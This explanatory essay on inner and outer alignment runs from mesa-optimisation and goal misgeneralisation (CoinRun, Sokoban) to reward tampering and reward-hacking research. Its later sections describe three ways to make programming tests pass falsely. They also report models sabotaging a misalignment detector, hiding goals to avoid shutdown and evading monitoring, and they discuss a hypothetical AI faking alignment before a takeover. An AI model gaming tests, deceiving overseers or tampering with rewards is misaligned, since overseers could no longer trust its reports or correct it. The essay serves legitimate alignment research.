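Much of the argument about what "search" means came from meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on many related tasks and learns to adapt to a new one. Wang and colleagues at DeepMind used a recurrent network, whose activations carry over between time steps. Most of their tasks were bandit problems, in which the levers had new payout rates each episode and the network had to find the best lever from the rewards it received. The network kept improving within an episode even with its weights fixed. Wang and colleagues described its activity as a learning algorithm separate from the one that had trained the weights, and some alignment researchers took this as evidence that mesa-optimisers arise easily.

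It takes very little to produce this improvement. Suppose one lever pays 80% of the time and the other 20%, and a network follows the fixed rule of repeating a lever that has just paid and switching after a failure. Its first pull wins half the time. From the second pull onwards it chooses the better lever 80% of the time, and its chance of winning is

$$0.8\times 0.8+0.2\times 0.2=0.68.$$

The network only has to remember which lever to pull next. A rule that counted the wins on each lever could get close to 80%. Nevan Wichers, a reader of the discussion, suggested that the DeepMind network might be doing something similar, such as usually picking the lever that had given the most reward over the last ten steps and otherwise choosing at random.

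Shah objected more generally that any good policy for a bandit problem has to depend on past rewards, since they are the only information about which lever is better. Reinforcement learning usually finds fairly good policies for such simple problems, so he considered the result roughly zero evidence that a network's weights encode a search algorithm. The person who had publicised the result replied that the researchers had also run an experiment to distinguish simple habit from look-ahead planning, and that it pointed to planning. In related work at OpenAI, a recurrent network had learned to find its way out of mazes, and the same person thought this was hard to explain without something one could reasonably call searching.

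"Search" has at least two meanings here. A network can search a model of the world, by comparing imagined routes before it moves, or search the world itself, by pulling both levers and staying with the better one. Under Demski's criterion, the second case, a bandit problem, is control, because every result along the way counts. Behaviour in the training tasks doesn't show which of these a network is doing, since a memorised rule and a planner may produce the same pulls. If every process that ends with a good choice counts as search, then the draught-follower counts too, and the 2019 definition excludes almost nothing.

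Demski called systems like this mesa-learners and asked why training would produce a learner inside a learner. The outer algorithm may get rewards too rarely to learn quickly, so an inner learner with its own, more frequent feedback could do better. Or the outer algorithm may adjust too slowly to suit every task. Hubinger added that the outer algorithm can learn from an action only after the agent has taken it, so the network itself has to do any learning needed to act well within an episode.

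He also thought there was no sharp line between learning and having a good model. Suppose a system forecasts weather in which rain becomes more likely the longer it has rained. A fixed model of this pattern will predict rain more confidently after each wet day, which looks like learning from examples. If the pattern keeps changing, the best fixed model has to cover more and more possible patterns, and at some point it is simpler to learn a general method of adapting. The line is also hard to draw for language models. If a model solves a sum after being given three worked examples in its prompt, it may have learned arithmetic from them, or it may only have recognised that the task is arithmetic, which it had already learned in training.

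The difference matters for alignment because learning a new task can take behaviour further from what training shaped than recognising a familiar one does. Demski conceded to Shah that the DeepMind result was only a small amount of evidence. But thinking about the range of cases still raised his estimate of how common inner alignment problems would be, because he saw no reason for systems to stop becoming more general.

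### Gradient descent inside a transformer

Research on transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, made the idea of an inner learner more precise. A transformer can learn in context, which means it picks up a pattern from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. Von Oswald and colleagues proposed in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) that the network does this by running gradient descent on the examples as it processes them.

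The simplest case is linear regression. The prompt contains pairs $(x_i,y_i)$ and a new input $x$, and the network has to predict the matching $y$. An ordinary learning algorithm would look for a vector $w$ that makes the squared error

$$L(w)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(w\cdot x_i-y_i\big)^2$$

small. One step of gradient descent from $w=0$, with step size $\eta$, gives a new vector $\hat w$ and a prediction:

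$$\hat w=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,x_i,\qquad \hat w\cdot x=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

The second formula compares the new input with each earlier one, multiplies the similarity by the earlier answer, and adds up the results. A transformer's attention layer, in its simplified linear form, does this kind of calculation. One such layer can therefore carry out one step of gradient descent, and several layers can carry out several.

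Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3, so the right answer is 6. With $\eta=0.2$, the first step gives $\hat w=0.1\times(2\times 1+4\times 2)=1$ and a prediction of 3. A second step raises the prediction to 4.5 and a third to 5.25. Each layer halves the remaining error, and the transformer's weights never change.

Von Oswald and colleagues first showed that weights with this effect exist, then presented evidence that training produces them. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) extends the hypothesis to predicting the next token (a word or part of one). Under this hypothesis, each time a token arrives, the network fits a small temporary model to the sequence so far and uses it to predict what follows. The paper calls this process "mesa-optimisation", a term it takes from Hubinger and colleagues.

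It is less clear how far the hypothesis holds. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that, under a certain condition on the training data, training converges to a network that performs one step of gradient descent on a least-squares problem. This inner learner recovers the true pattern only under a stronger condition on the data. Without the first condition, the trained network generally does not perform plain gradient descent on that problem. The review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the evidence as overwhelming for simple supervised tasks, but the study of complex tasks as very limited. It also calls for better methods of distinguishing mesa-optimisation from other kinds of in-context learning.

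Whether such a network passes the 2019 test is debatable. The 2019 paper counts machine learning algorithms as optimisers because they search for good parameters, which suggests that a copy of one inside a network should count too. But the one-step network multiplies and adds without calculating $L$. The loss explains why those multiplications are useful, but it is hard to find a place in the network where the loss is "explicitly represented".

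Even if the network passed the test, it would not have a long-term goal. $L$ ranks values of $w$ by how well they fit the numbers in one prompt. It does not rank actions or future states of the world. Deceptive alignment needs an objective that extends across parameter updates, and $L$ covers only the current prompt. The inner and outer objectives can still differ. Given the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 4), the least-squares answer is $w=1.8$, which predicts 5.4 for an input of 3. If the intended rule was squaring, the right answer is 9, so the prediction is wrong even though the inner optimiser minimised $L$ exactly. This arguably meets the definition of an inner alignment failure, but it has little in common with the failures that made people worry about mesa-optimisers.

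### Plans in a Sokoban player

Clearer evidence of inner search comes from an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable, and planning ahead helps. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied the agent, called DRC, in *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning*. DRC had learned the game by trial and error. "Model-free" means that its designers had given it no model of the game and no planning routine.

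Bush and colleagues first used probes, simple classifiers for reading a concept from a network's internal activations, to look for concepts that a planner would need. They then examined how the agent formed plans from these concepts. Finally, they intervened on the plans inside the network and checked whether the agent's behaviour changed. This last step matters most for the definition, because a probe may detect information that the network contains but never uses. The interventions did change behaviour, so the plans were among the causes of the agent's moves.

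Two further results fit this interpretation. The plans emerged in training when the agent began to benefit from extra computing time before acting, as one would expect of a planner but not of a set of reflexes. The planning procedure also resembled a parallel bidirectional search, which works forwards from the starting point and backwards from the goal until the two paths meet. Bush and colleagues describe their results as the first mechanistic evidence that a model-free agent can learn to plan, and relate them to the planning and reasoning that language models seem to acquire through reinforcement learning.

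DRC is therefore much closer to being a mesa-searcher than the bandit network is. It remains unclear whether DRC has an explicit objective, which is part of the 2019 test. A search that connects a box to a square has to detect success, but it doesn't need a separate function that scores plans. Knowing a plan also isn't enough to identify its goal. If the marked squares had been green in every training puzzle, the same plans would fit either a goal of putting boxes on marked squares or a goal of putting them on green squares.

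### Two ways to define the problem by behaviour

A definition can also leave out the model's internals. In 2021 Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco contrasted two approaches that alignment researchers had been mixing up. The objective-focused approach, used in the 2019 paper and in Hubinger's restatement, requires a base objective that would reward the right behaviour in every situation the model might meet, and then a model that has adopted this objective. The generalisation-focused approach, which Koch and Langosco credit to Shah, requires an objective that produces the right behaviour on the training distribution, and then a model that behaves acceptably on all other inputs.

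The approaches classify some failures differently. Suppose the designers reward the maze robot for touching the green arrow, which always marks the exit in training. On the objective-focused approach, this reward is bad because it favours dead ends once the arrow has moved. On the generalisation-focused approach, the reward is fine because it produces exactly the behaviour the designers want in the training mazes, and any later failure is a robustness problem. Koch and Langosco support this view by arguing that training never uses the scores a reward function would give to situations that don't occur in it, so those scores can't affect the model.

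Koch and Langosco also had doubts about relying on a behavioural objective. A finite record of behaviour fits many objectives, and anyone who knew what the model would do in every situation would already know whether it is safe. Correcting the inferred objective for the model's mistakes requires deciding which oddities are mistakes and which are strange preferences. They still expected the objective-focused approach to be useful if models plan with internal goals and researchers learn to read those goals.

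### CoinRun

Koch and Langosco first described their experiment as showing failures of objective robustness, and later adopted Shah's term, goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines this as occurring when an agent gets little reward in a new environment because it continues to act capably but appears to optimise a different reward.

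In the simple video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to a coin worth 10 points, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels, the experimenters put it in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent crossed these levels competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had fitted the training levels equally well, like policies E and G, and the agent had learned something close to "go right".

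When only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent missed far fewer coins in the test, and more variety helped further. Even the agent that had never seen a misplaced coin missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see the coin would have, so it may not have been completely indifferent to the coin. Variety was less effective in a maze game. An agent trained with cheese in the top right corner kept using the corner as a guide when the cheese was only somewhere near it, until the region where the cheese could appear became quite large.

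Langosco and colleagues found two learned proxies in one CoinRun agent. One part of the agent chose its actions and another, the critic, estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the experimenters made this wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials where it got that far, leaving the positions the critic rated highest. An engineer who inferred the agent's objective from the critic would therefore have predicted the wrong behaviour. This is a problem for anyone hoping to find a single mesa-objective inside a network, although CoinRun agents are small and the researchers state that they did not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

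Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 200 million training steps. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A baseline that cycled at random between three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%, so the agent probably got most of its coins by running into them. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the 3.63-percentage-point difference to better avoidance of monsters and holes. In one level, they saw the agent jump against the right-hand wall for ever with the coin in view behind it. Their scores differ considerably from the original ones because the two teams used different baselines. In this game, a success rate alone is weak evidence of an agent's goal.

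The developers then tested their own method, which explored 50 new levels without receiving any reward and produced two candidate reward functions, roughly "get the coin" and "go right". A person picked the right one, and after another 100,000 steps of training on it, the agent got the coin 71.70% of the time. An agent that maximised the average of the two candidates, without human input, got it 65.42% of the time. The method resembles the consensus algorithm in that it keeps both hypotheses and uses one human answer to choose between them. However, the method is proprietary and its developers ran the test, so the result needs independent confirmation.

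### Goals and capabilities

Koch and Langosco's first criticism of the objective-focused approach was that failures of capability and failures of objective do not separate cleanly. For example, one can say that the CoinRun agent knew how to get past obstacles but had the wrong goal, or that it never learned to find coins. They thought the first description more natural but admitted that the second was possible. If one measures capability by the base objective, every incapable agent also fails to pursue that objective. They proposed a spectrum from agents that stop doing anything sensible to agents that skilfully do the wrong thing.

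Langosco and colleagues tried to draw the line mathematically. They compare two explanations of a path $\tau$ through the environment:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The first sum models the system as an agent that pursues some reward $R$, and the second models it as a device that follows some fixed policy $d$ and has no goal. The weights $\eta$ are priors over rewards and over devices. A system shows goal misgeneralisation if it gets a low reward in the test and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is, on average, larger than $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$.

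They calculated both sums for a small grid in which each possible reward was for reaching a single square. For a policy that reliably went to the goal's old position, the negative log probability was 14.1 when the policy was treated as an agent and 30 when it was treated as a device. Lower numbers mean a better explanation, so by this measure the policy was an agent with the wrong goal. For a policy that had memorised one path and behaved randomly elsewhere, the numbers were 72 and 69, which slightly favours the device. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible on larger problems. It also needs a prior over goals, so whether a system has a goal depends partly on which goals the observer finds plausible. Restricting the rewards to single squares excluded trivial ones, such as a reward for doing whatever the system does.

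*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a practical test that does not require the model to represent any goal internally. A model is capable of a task in some setting if it needs little tuning to perform the task well there, compared with learning it from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the model could pursue the intended goal in the test setting but does not, and its behaviour is consistent with some other goal. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional.

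"Goal Misgeneralization" (Shah et al., 2022) describes an agent that earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow an expert that knew the order. Paired with a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed the bot and kept incurring penalties, although it could observe them. When the experimenters turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. In another example, they showed the language model Gopher ten dialogues in which it had to ask for two unknown values before evaluating an expression. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" It could do the arithmetic but behaved as if it had to ask at least one question first.

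Applied to CoinRun, the test is whether a little further training would make the agent go for misplaced coins. We can't tell from the result with 2% random coins, because those agents saw such levels throughout training. Armstrong's result is more relevant. If his agent had already trained for the usual 200 million steps, the extra 100,000 added only 0.05%, and the improvement suggests that the agent already had most of the necessary skill.

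A definition that sorts goals into right and wrong doesn't fit intermediate cases well. One agent in Shah's paper had to collect apples and avoid monsters, which it could destroy by picking up shields. It trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always present, and was then tested for 200 steps. After destroying the monsters it went on collecting too many shields, but not as many as an agent that always preferred them would have, so its apparent goal was somewhere between the intended one and "prefer shields". An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like one trained on episodes of 200.

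### What each answer is good for

In fixed-objective search, the score already covers every situation that matters, so a candidate's contents are important only if they can interfere with the base search. A definition that requires explicit search identifies the candidates that could plan to interfere, but it misses a gene that biases its own inheritance. Including controllers hardly helps, because such a gene doesn't steer by feedback either. Learning during use adds nothing here, since the score includes the results of any adaptation. For example, the rule for the two levers wins 68% of its later pulls, and that figure fully measures how good it is. Goal misgeneralisation requires a new situation, so Policy C is not a case of it, because it loses points in the training mazes.

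Under uncertainty, knowing what is inside a model can replace some of the missing information. If engineers could find the map-using robot's rule for scoring routes, they could work out where it would go in a maze they had never built. A draught-following robot has no such rule, so a definition that counts controllers as inner optimisers covers more failures but loses this advantage. An inner learner adds a second prior, so its designers need to know both which learner their training will select and what that learner will infer from the first few mazes it encounters after deployment.

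The behavioural approach covers all of these systems, and engineers can apply it to any environment they can build. A learner that changes its own surroundings needs no separate test environment. In another of Shah's examples, an agent earned rewards for felling trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer remained. As it became good at felling, it cleared almost the whole forest and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned restraint. When the experimenters let the regrowth rate fall to zero, the trees never grew back.

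But a behavioural definition may identify a deceptive planner's failure only when it is too late, because the planner acts exactly like policy E throughout training and in any test it recognises as a test. Probes could in principle find its plans earlier. The Sokoban study provides some evidence for this, but Bush and colleagues knew the rules of the game and could guess which concepts a planner would need. An engineer examining a general-purpose model has no such list of goals to probe for.

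## Reward and learned goals in reinforcement learning and language models

Some agents that learn from reward have a separate part that rates their plans, so an engineer who can't list an agent's possible goals may still know which part to examine. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes calls such an agent inner aligned if it learns to rate plans according to the reward they would bring. He borrowed the term from "Risks from Learned Optimization" and thinks the two uses have a lot in common, but his version concerns a single agent learning over its own lifetime and doesn't require an outer process to select a mesa-optimiser.

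### The actor and the critic

An actor-critic agent learns two things at once. Its actor chooses actions, and its critic estimates how much reward will follow from a situation $s$, written $V(s)$. The reward function is ordinary code. In chess, for example, it might return 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. After each step, the agent calculates how far off the critic was:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

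Here $r_t$ is the reward for the step, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the maze robot's critic values a junction at 60, the next step brings no reward, and the critic values the position after it at 80. With $\gamma=1$, the error is $0+80-60=20$. The critic raises its estimate for the junction, and the actor becomes more likely to take the same step again.

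Byrnes considers agents that also have a model of the world. Such an agent imagines several plans, its critic rates them, and it carries out one with a high rating. The reward function affects this choice only through its past corrections to the critic. An agent can therefore come to want the wrong thing in two ways. In an outer failure, the reward function rewards the agent for doing the wrong thing or punishes it for doing the right thing. In an inner failure, the rewards are right, but the agent does the right thing for the wrong reasons.

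The green arrow can produce an inner failure in a simple critic. Suppose the critic rates a plan by adding two signals, "leads to the exit" and "leads to something green", each multiplied by a learned weight. The robot's camera detects green easily, so the green signal has a strength of 2 and the exit signal a strength of 1. In training the two always occur together and the reward is 100. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent raises them in proportion to the signals and stops at 20 for the exit and 40 for green, where the critic's prediction of $20\times 1+40\times 2=100$ matches every training reward. When someone moves the arrow to a dead end, the critic gives the exit a value of 20 and the dead end a value of 80, so the robot walks to the dead end, which the designers never rewarded it for doing.

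This division depends on two features of the agents Byrnes describes. First, the critic has to choose the plans, whereas the critic in the CoinRun experiment on goal misgeneralisation only helped to train the actor. Second, the reward has to depend only on what the agent does, not on what it thinks, which Byrnes calls a "behaviorist" reward. If the designers add a probe that reads the robot's plans and subtracts points whenever it aims for green, doing the right thing for the wrong reason earns a low reward, and a faulty probe is a mistake in the reward function. Byrnes accepts that the two categories can break down in such cases. His division best fits designs with behaviorist rewards, but he expects those designs to fail and thinks rewards that depend on the agent's thoughts are the only hope for safety.

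A commenter objected that the words "inner" and "outer" suggest that a good reward only needs to be internalised. Rewards from training may have no definite implications for new situations, and an agent can come to value different parts of the process that produces a reward, such as the task, the approval of the person watching or the button that person presses. Byrnes agreed about the problem and would classify all of it as inner alignment. He added that an inner alignment failure isn't the same as deception, since an agent with a wrong goal may deceive people however it got that goal.

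### When better predictions make things worse

Suppose one maze contains a maintenance panel through which the robot can set its own reward to a million. The designers want the robot to leave the panel alone. At first the critic gives the panel no value, which is a bad forecast because using the panel would bring far more reward than any exit. An update that corrects the forecast makes the critic match the reward more closely, so it improves inner alignment by Byrnes's definition, but it also makes the robot inclined to tamper with its reward.

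Byrnes presents this as a dilemma. If the critic predicts the reward of every plan perfectly, tampering looks very attractive to the agent. If it doesn't, the agent is inner misaligned by definition. He concludes that he doesn't want this update, whatever it does for inner alignment.

The learning algorithm corrects the critic with whatever number it receives, so denying that a number entered through the panel is a real reward would change the definition but not what the robot learns. The million points do seem to be an outer failure, since they reward the wrong action. Improving inner alignment can therefore make an existing outer failure more dangerous.

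Agents may not take every opportunity to tamper. Byrnes points out that a person who expects certain philosophy books to make them stop caring about their children has a reason not to read them. Similarly, a robot that values exits might avoid the panel because it foresees that the million points would change its preferences. That would protect a good goal, but a robot that valued green things could protect its goal from correction in the same way.

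### Shah's quiz

If the two terms named clearly different failures, researchers should agree on how to apply them. Rohin Shah informally tested whether they do and described the results in January 2023. He gave more than ten full-time alignment researchers two short stories about an AI system that writes pull requests (proposed code changes). Programmers merge the useful ones and reward the system for them, and never misjudge a request during training.

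In the first story, the deployed system builds farms where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that add useless print statements. Most of the researchers called this outer misalignment. In the second story, the system had also noticed it was in training, and had written useful pull requests to win people's trust while already planning to take over the world. Almost all of the researchers called this inner misalignment.

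Shah pointed out that the second story is the first with more information. If the longer version is clearly an inner failure, the shorter one has to be either inner or ambiguous. Someone could answer otherwise without contradiction if they considered the extra details very unlikely, and one reader said he had reasoned roughly this way. Shah doubted that this explained most of the answers. The quiz was small and informal, and people changed their minds quickly once they discussed it, so it is better evidence of confused first reactions than of settled disagreement.

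Shah then tried to find a rule that would classify both stories. One can compare the designers' objective with the system's behaviour, but the objective could be "how well the request works, as judged by a programmer" or "the probability that a programmer merges it", and the rewards in training fit both. Choosing between them requires deciding what reward the programmers would have given inside a farm. A commenter objected, as Koch and Langosco did, that training never uses such a reward.

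One can instead call a failure inner if the feedback in training was good. Both stories then describe inner failures, which is also how Byrnes classified them in reply. But if good feedback has to reward only good work done for good reasons, the second story describes an outer failure, because the programmers rewarded work that the system did to trick them. Classifying failures by their main cause doesn't resolve this, since many failures have several.

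Shah concluded that the terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment" are more useful for structuring a plan than for sorting failures. In his example plan, designers decide what counts as good feedback, build a process that provides it, and then look for new situations in which the system would still act badly. The second step resembles outer alignment and the third resembles inner alignment. Even for this plan, he preferred to talk about the quality of the feedback and the range of the data. He accepted that some simple cases are clear, and that people could reasonably call CoinRun a case of inner misalignment.

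### Reward as a tool for shaping a model

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Alex Turner also criticises the plan itself. He quotes Paul Christiano's two-step version, in which designers first find an objective that captures what people want and then build a system that has internalised it. Turner thinks both steps are harder than the problem they are supposed to solve.

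Turner's main argument is that a reward in training changes the network's parameters and so strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. He compares reward to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the finished statue. On this view, designers should ask what a series of rewards will teach a particular network, and the network need not learn to pursue reward.

Turner also argues that copying the objective would be dangerous. Suppose designers want an AI that makes diamonds, and they score each plan by how many diamonds a very intelligent person would expect from it. An AI that has fully internalised this score wants high scores, not diamonds. It will look for plans that fool the person, and Turner is 95% confident that such plans exist for any real task. An AI that wants diamonds also evaluates its plans, but it has no reason to fool its own evaluation, because it would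 end up with fewer diamonds.

The best reply does not dispute Turner's account of training but defends good rewards on other grounds. Byrnes, who endorses the essay's title, argues that if a reward function already responds to exactly the behaviour the designers want, replacing it with one that sometimes rewards other behaviour seems likely only to make things worse. The agent may still acquire the wrong goal, but that is a reason to change the training environment. In a related reply, another researcher argues that a reward process has to withstand only the attempts to fool it that the particular AI can make, and that people can use the AI itself to help check its work.

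These replies seem right about the value of accurate rewards, although animal trainers reward rough approximations of a trick before the animal can perform it. But the replies don't show that a network will adopt the reward as its goal. Turner predicted that agents probably wouldn't make reward their main goal, and experiments on language models have since begun to test that prediction.

### From cheating on tests to sabotage

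Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known of these experiments in November 2025. They studied reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward without doing the task its designers intended. They first gave a pretrained language model information on how to cheat on programming tests, either in its prompt or through extra training on synthetic documents describing the cheats. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on Anthropic's real programming environments, where the cheats worked.

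A program could trick the tests in three ways. It could exit with a success code before the tests ran their checks. It could return an object that evaluates as equal to anything, so that every comparison with the right answer succeeds. It could also add a configuration file that makes the testing software report failures as passes.

The arithmetic of a common training method shows why the hints matter. Open reproductions of the experiment use group relative policy optimisation or a variant of it, which has the model attempt each task several times and compares the rewards:

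$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes attempt $i$ more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two attempts out of eight pass by cheating and earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, $A_i$ is about 1.73 for each cheating attempt and about −0.58 for each of the others. If nobody had told the model about cheating and all eight attempts failed, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the task.

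The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* (2025) reports that an Anthropic model that learned to cheat also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to be aligned. When someone asked about its goals, its private reasoning gave hacking Anthropic's servers as a goal and concluded that admitting this would get it shut down, and it wrote a harmless-sounding answer. When researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment. Nobody had trained it to do these other things, and researchers call this kind of spread from cheating to other bad behaviour emergent misalignment.

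After further training on human feedback, the model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned on programming tasks. Changing the prompt during the original training worked much better. When the prompt allowed reward hacking, the model still cheated and was rewarded for it, but it showed far less sabotage and deception elsewhere. Misalignment was far higher when the prompt strictly forbade hacking. Anthropic calls the permissive version an inoculation prompt and says it uses the technique when training Claude. Its explanation is that training a model to cheat with permission does not teach it to connect cheating with other bad behaviour.

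### Attempts to reproduce the result

The UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models, as Golechha, Black and Bloom describe in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). The researchers wrote roughly 70,000 synthetic documents and trained models from two families, Olmo and GPT-OSS, on programming contests with the same three weaknesses. After training on the documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat without hints in the prompt, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The table gives the share of misaligned answers in the runs that learned to cheat.

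| Model and run | General questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |

Most of the effect therefore comes from one test, in which the model can blame a colleague. The smaller model's results are also harder to interpret, because a version trained without an opportunity to cheat became slightly more misaligned too. In two models, the synthetic documents alone raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not found. Some of the misalignment in those models may have come from training on documents about cheating.

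The effect of the prompt was also less clear. Golechha and colleagues trained the 7B model with six versions of it, and the model learned to cheat under all of them. They report that misalignment on two tests was highest "with inoculation prompts", but they use this phrase for prompts that forbid cheating as well as prompts that allow it. The result neither confirms nor clearly contradicts Anthropic's finding.

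Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), found hardly any broader misalignment. They trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on more varied programming tasks without telling them about possible cheats, and both models discovered some. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before it started, and in one environment it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. After training, both models cheated more on new tasks, including a chess task, but they scored about zero on the tests Anthropic had used, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor, which it had also done before training.

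Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to produce misalignment on purpose, by adding a prompt that called cheating "profoundly unsafe and completely unacceptable". Rewards dropped temporarily and then recovered, and the models never mentioned the prompt. The models had already learned to cheat before the prompt appeared, which weakens this as evidence against Anthropic's result. Ordinary training on examples of insecure code did make the models broadly misaligned, so they were capable of it. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that their models learned a collection of tricks rather than a general attitude. A commenter added that several earlier attempts to produce the effect had failed and nobody had published them, so the published record may exaggerate how common it is.

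Tests may also fail to detect the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when the prompt asked for answers in a format that resembled code, 22.3% of them were misaligned.

Dubiński and colleagues found a similar pattern with inoculation prompts. Models trained with them looked aligned on standard questions, but the misalignment could return when the models were given the inoculation prompt, a harmless prompt of a similar form, or a prompt with the opposite meaning. The effect was smaller when the training examples came from the model itself or included its reasoning, and both conditions probably apply to Anthropic's training. The results raise a doubt about inoculation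 in reinforcement learning, but the researchers used supervised examples throughout and did not test it there.

### The outer and inner parts of the failure

The cheating itself looks like an outer failure. The tests gave full reward to programs that did not solve the task, which is what Byrnes means by rewarding the wrong thing. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, measured the cheating separately by running every program through two evaluators. The first was the exploitable test that provided the reward. The second called the program's main function directly and compared its answers as text, so none of the three tricks worked. They counted a program as a reward hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the first evaluator and failed the second.

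The sabotage looks more like an inner failure, since no test rewarded the model for weakening a safety tool. But Byrnes's definition assumes correct rewards, and here they were wrong. His comparison between critic and reward can't be made either, at least in the open reproductions, because they use group relative policy optimisation, which has no critic and instead scores each attempt against the average of its group.

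Two of Anthropic's interventions distinguish the causes more clearly than the labels do. Preventing the model from hacking also prevented the broader misalignment, so the bad reward was a necessary part of the cause in that experiment. Telling the model in the prompt that hacking was allowed mostly prevented the broader misalignment too, even though the tests still rewarded the same programs, so the bad reward was not sufficient on its own. What the model learned beyond cheating depended on how it generalised, which depends on its inductive bias and on what it already associated with cheating.

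This supports Turner's description of training fairly well, because the same reward for the same program strengthened different things depending on the context in which the model wrote it. It also supports the reply to Turner, because accurate tests would have prevented the damage even if nobody understood what the model was learning.

Someone who follows Wentworth could still describe both interventions as outer ones, because an objective that includes the data also includes the prompt. A reward for cheating contradicts a prompt that forbids cheating but agrees with one that allows it, so the permissive prompt brings the objective closer to what the designers asked for, even though the reward code stays the same. This description is consistent, but predicting that a model which breaks one rule for a reward will go on to sabotage safety research also requires some knowledge of the model.

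Forbidding reward hacks does not reliably stop a model from using them while the tests still reward them. Hu and colleagues trained four open models under prompts that ranged from asking them to cheat to forbidding it. The prohibitions delayed and reduced cheating but didn't prevent it. One model could still recognise the tricks as reward hacks, but when it used them itself, it described them as precautions against reward hacking.

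They also found that models can pick up cheating from examples. They took programs written by a model that had learned to cheat in training, and asked models that had not had this training to use them as references for other tasks. With ten such examples, 84.9% of the programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote were reward hacks, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Nobody rewarded these models for copying, and their parameters didn't change. Neither of Byrnes's categories applies directly, since both describe what an agent learns from its rewards.

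### Models that seek reward

In 2026, Anthropic followed up its experiment with a larger one. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes Hacker-Opus, a Claude Opus-sized model that Anthropic trained on 80 production environments it knew to be hackable. The model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks in simulations, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring, but it remained aligned in tests without a clear grader. Anthropic describes it as a model that seeks reward within the current episode.

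*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports a similar change in reward-hacking versions of Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, the two models that Yudelson and Ivanov had trained. The method changes a model's beliefs about what a grader rewards and about what the developers prefer, and compares how strongly each belief affects its behaviour. After training on reward hacks, beliefs about the grader affected behaviour more than before, and the increase was much larger in GPT-OSS.

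This evidence counts against a strong form of Turner's prediction, since some models do come to act as if reward were their goal, but it doesn't show that this is the usual result. Yudelson and Ivanov's models often failed to look for an easy exploit in unfamiliar tasks, as one would expect if they had learned a set of tricks and only a weak tendency to pursue reward.

Hacker-Opus also resembles Byrnes's robot with the maintenance panel. If a model pursues the reward it was trained on, its goal closely matches the base objective, so it is inner aligned in roughly the original sense. It is dangerous because the reward is a bad goal. If the model tampers with the reward, whether it still counts as inner aligned depends on whether the base objective is the rule the designers wrote or the number the computer records. Tampering increases the recorded number but earns no points under the rule.

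### Current usage

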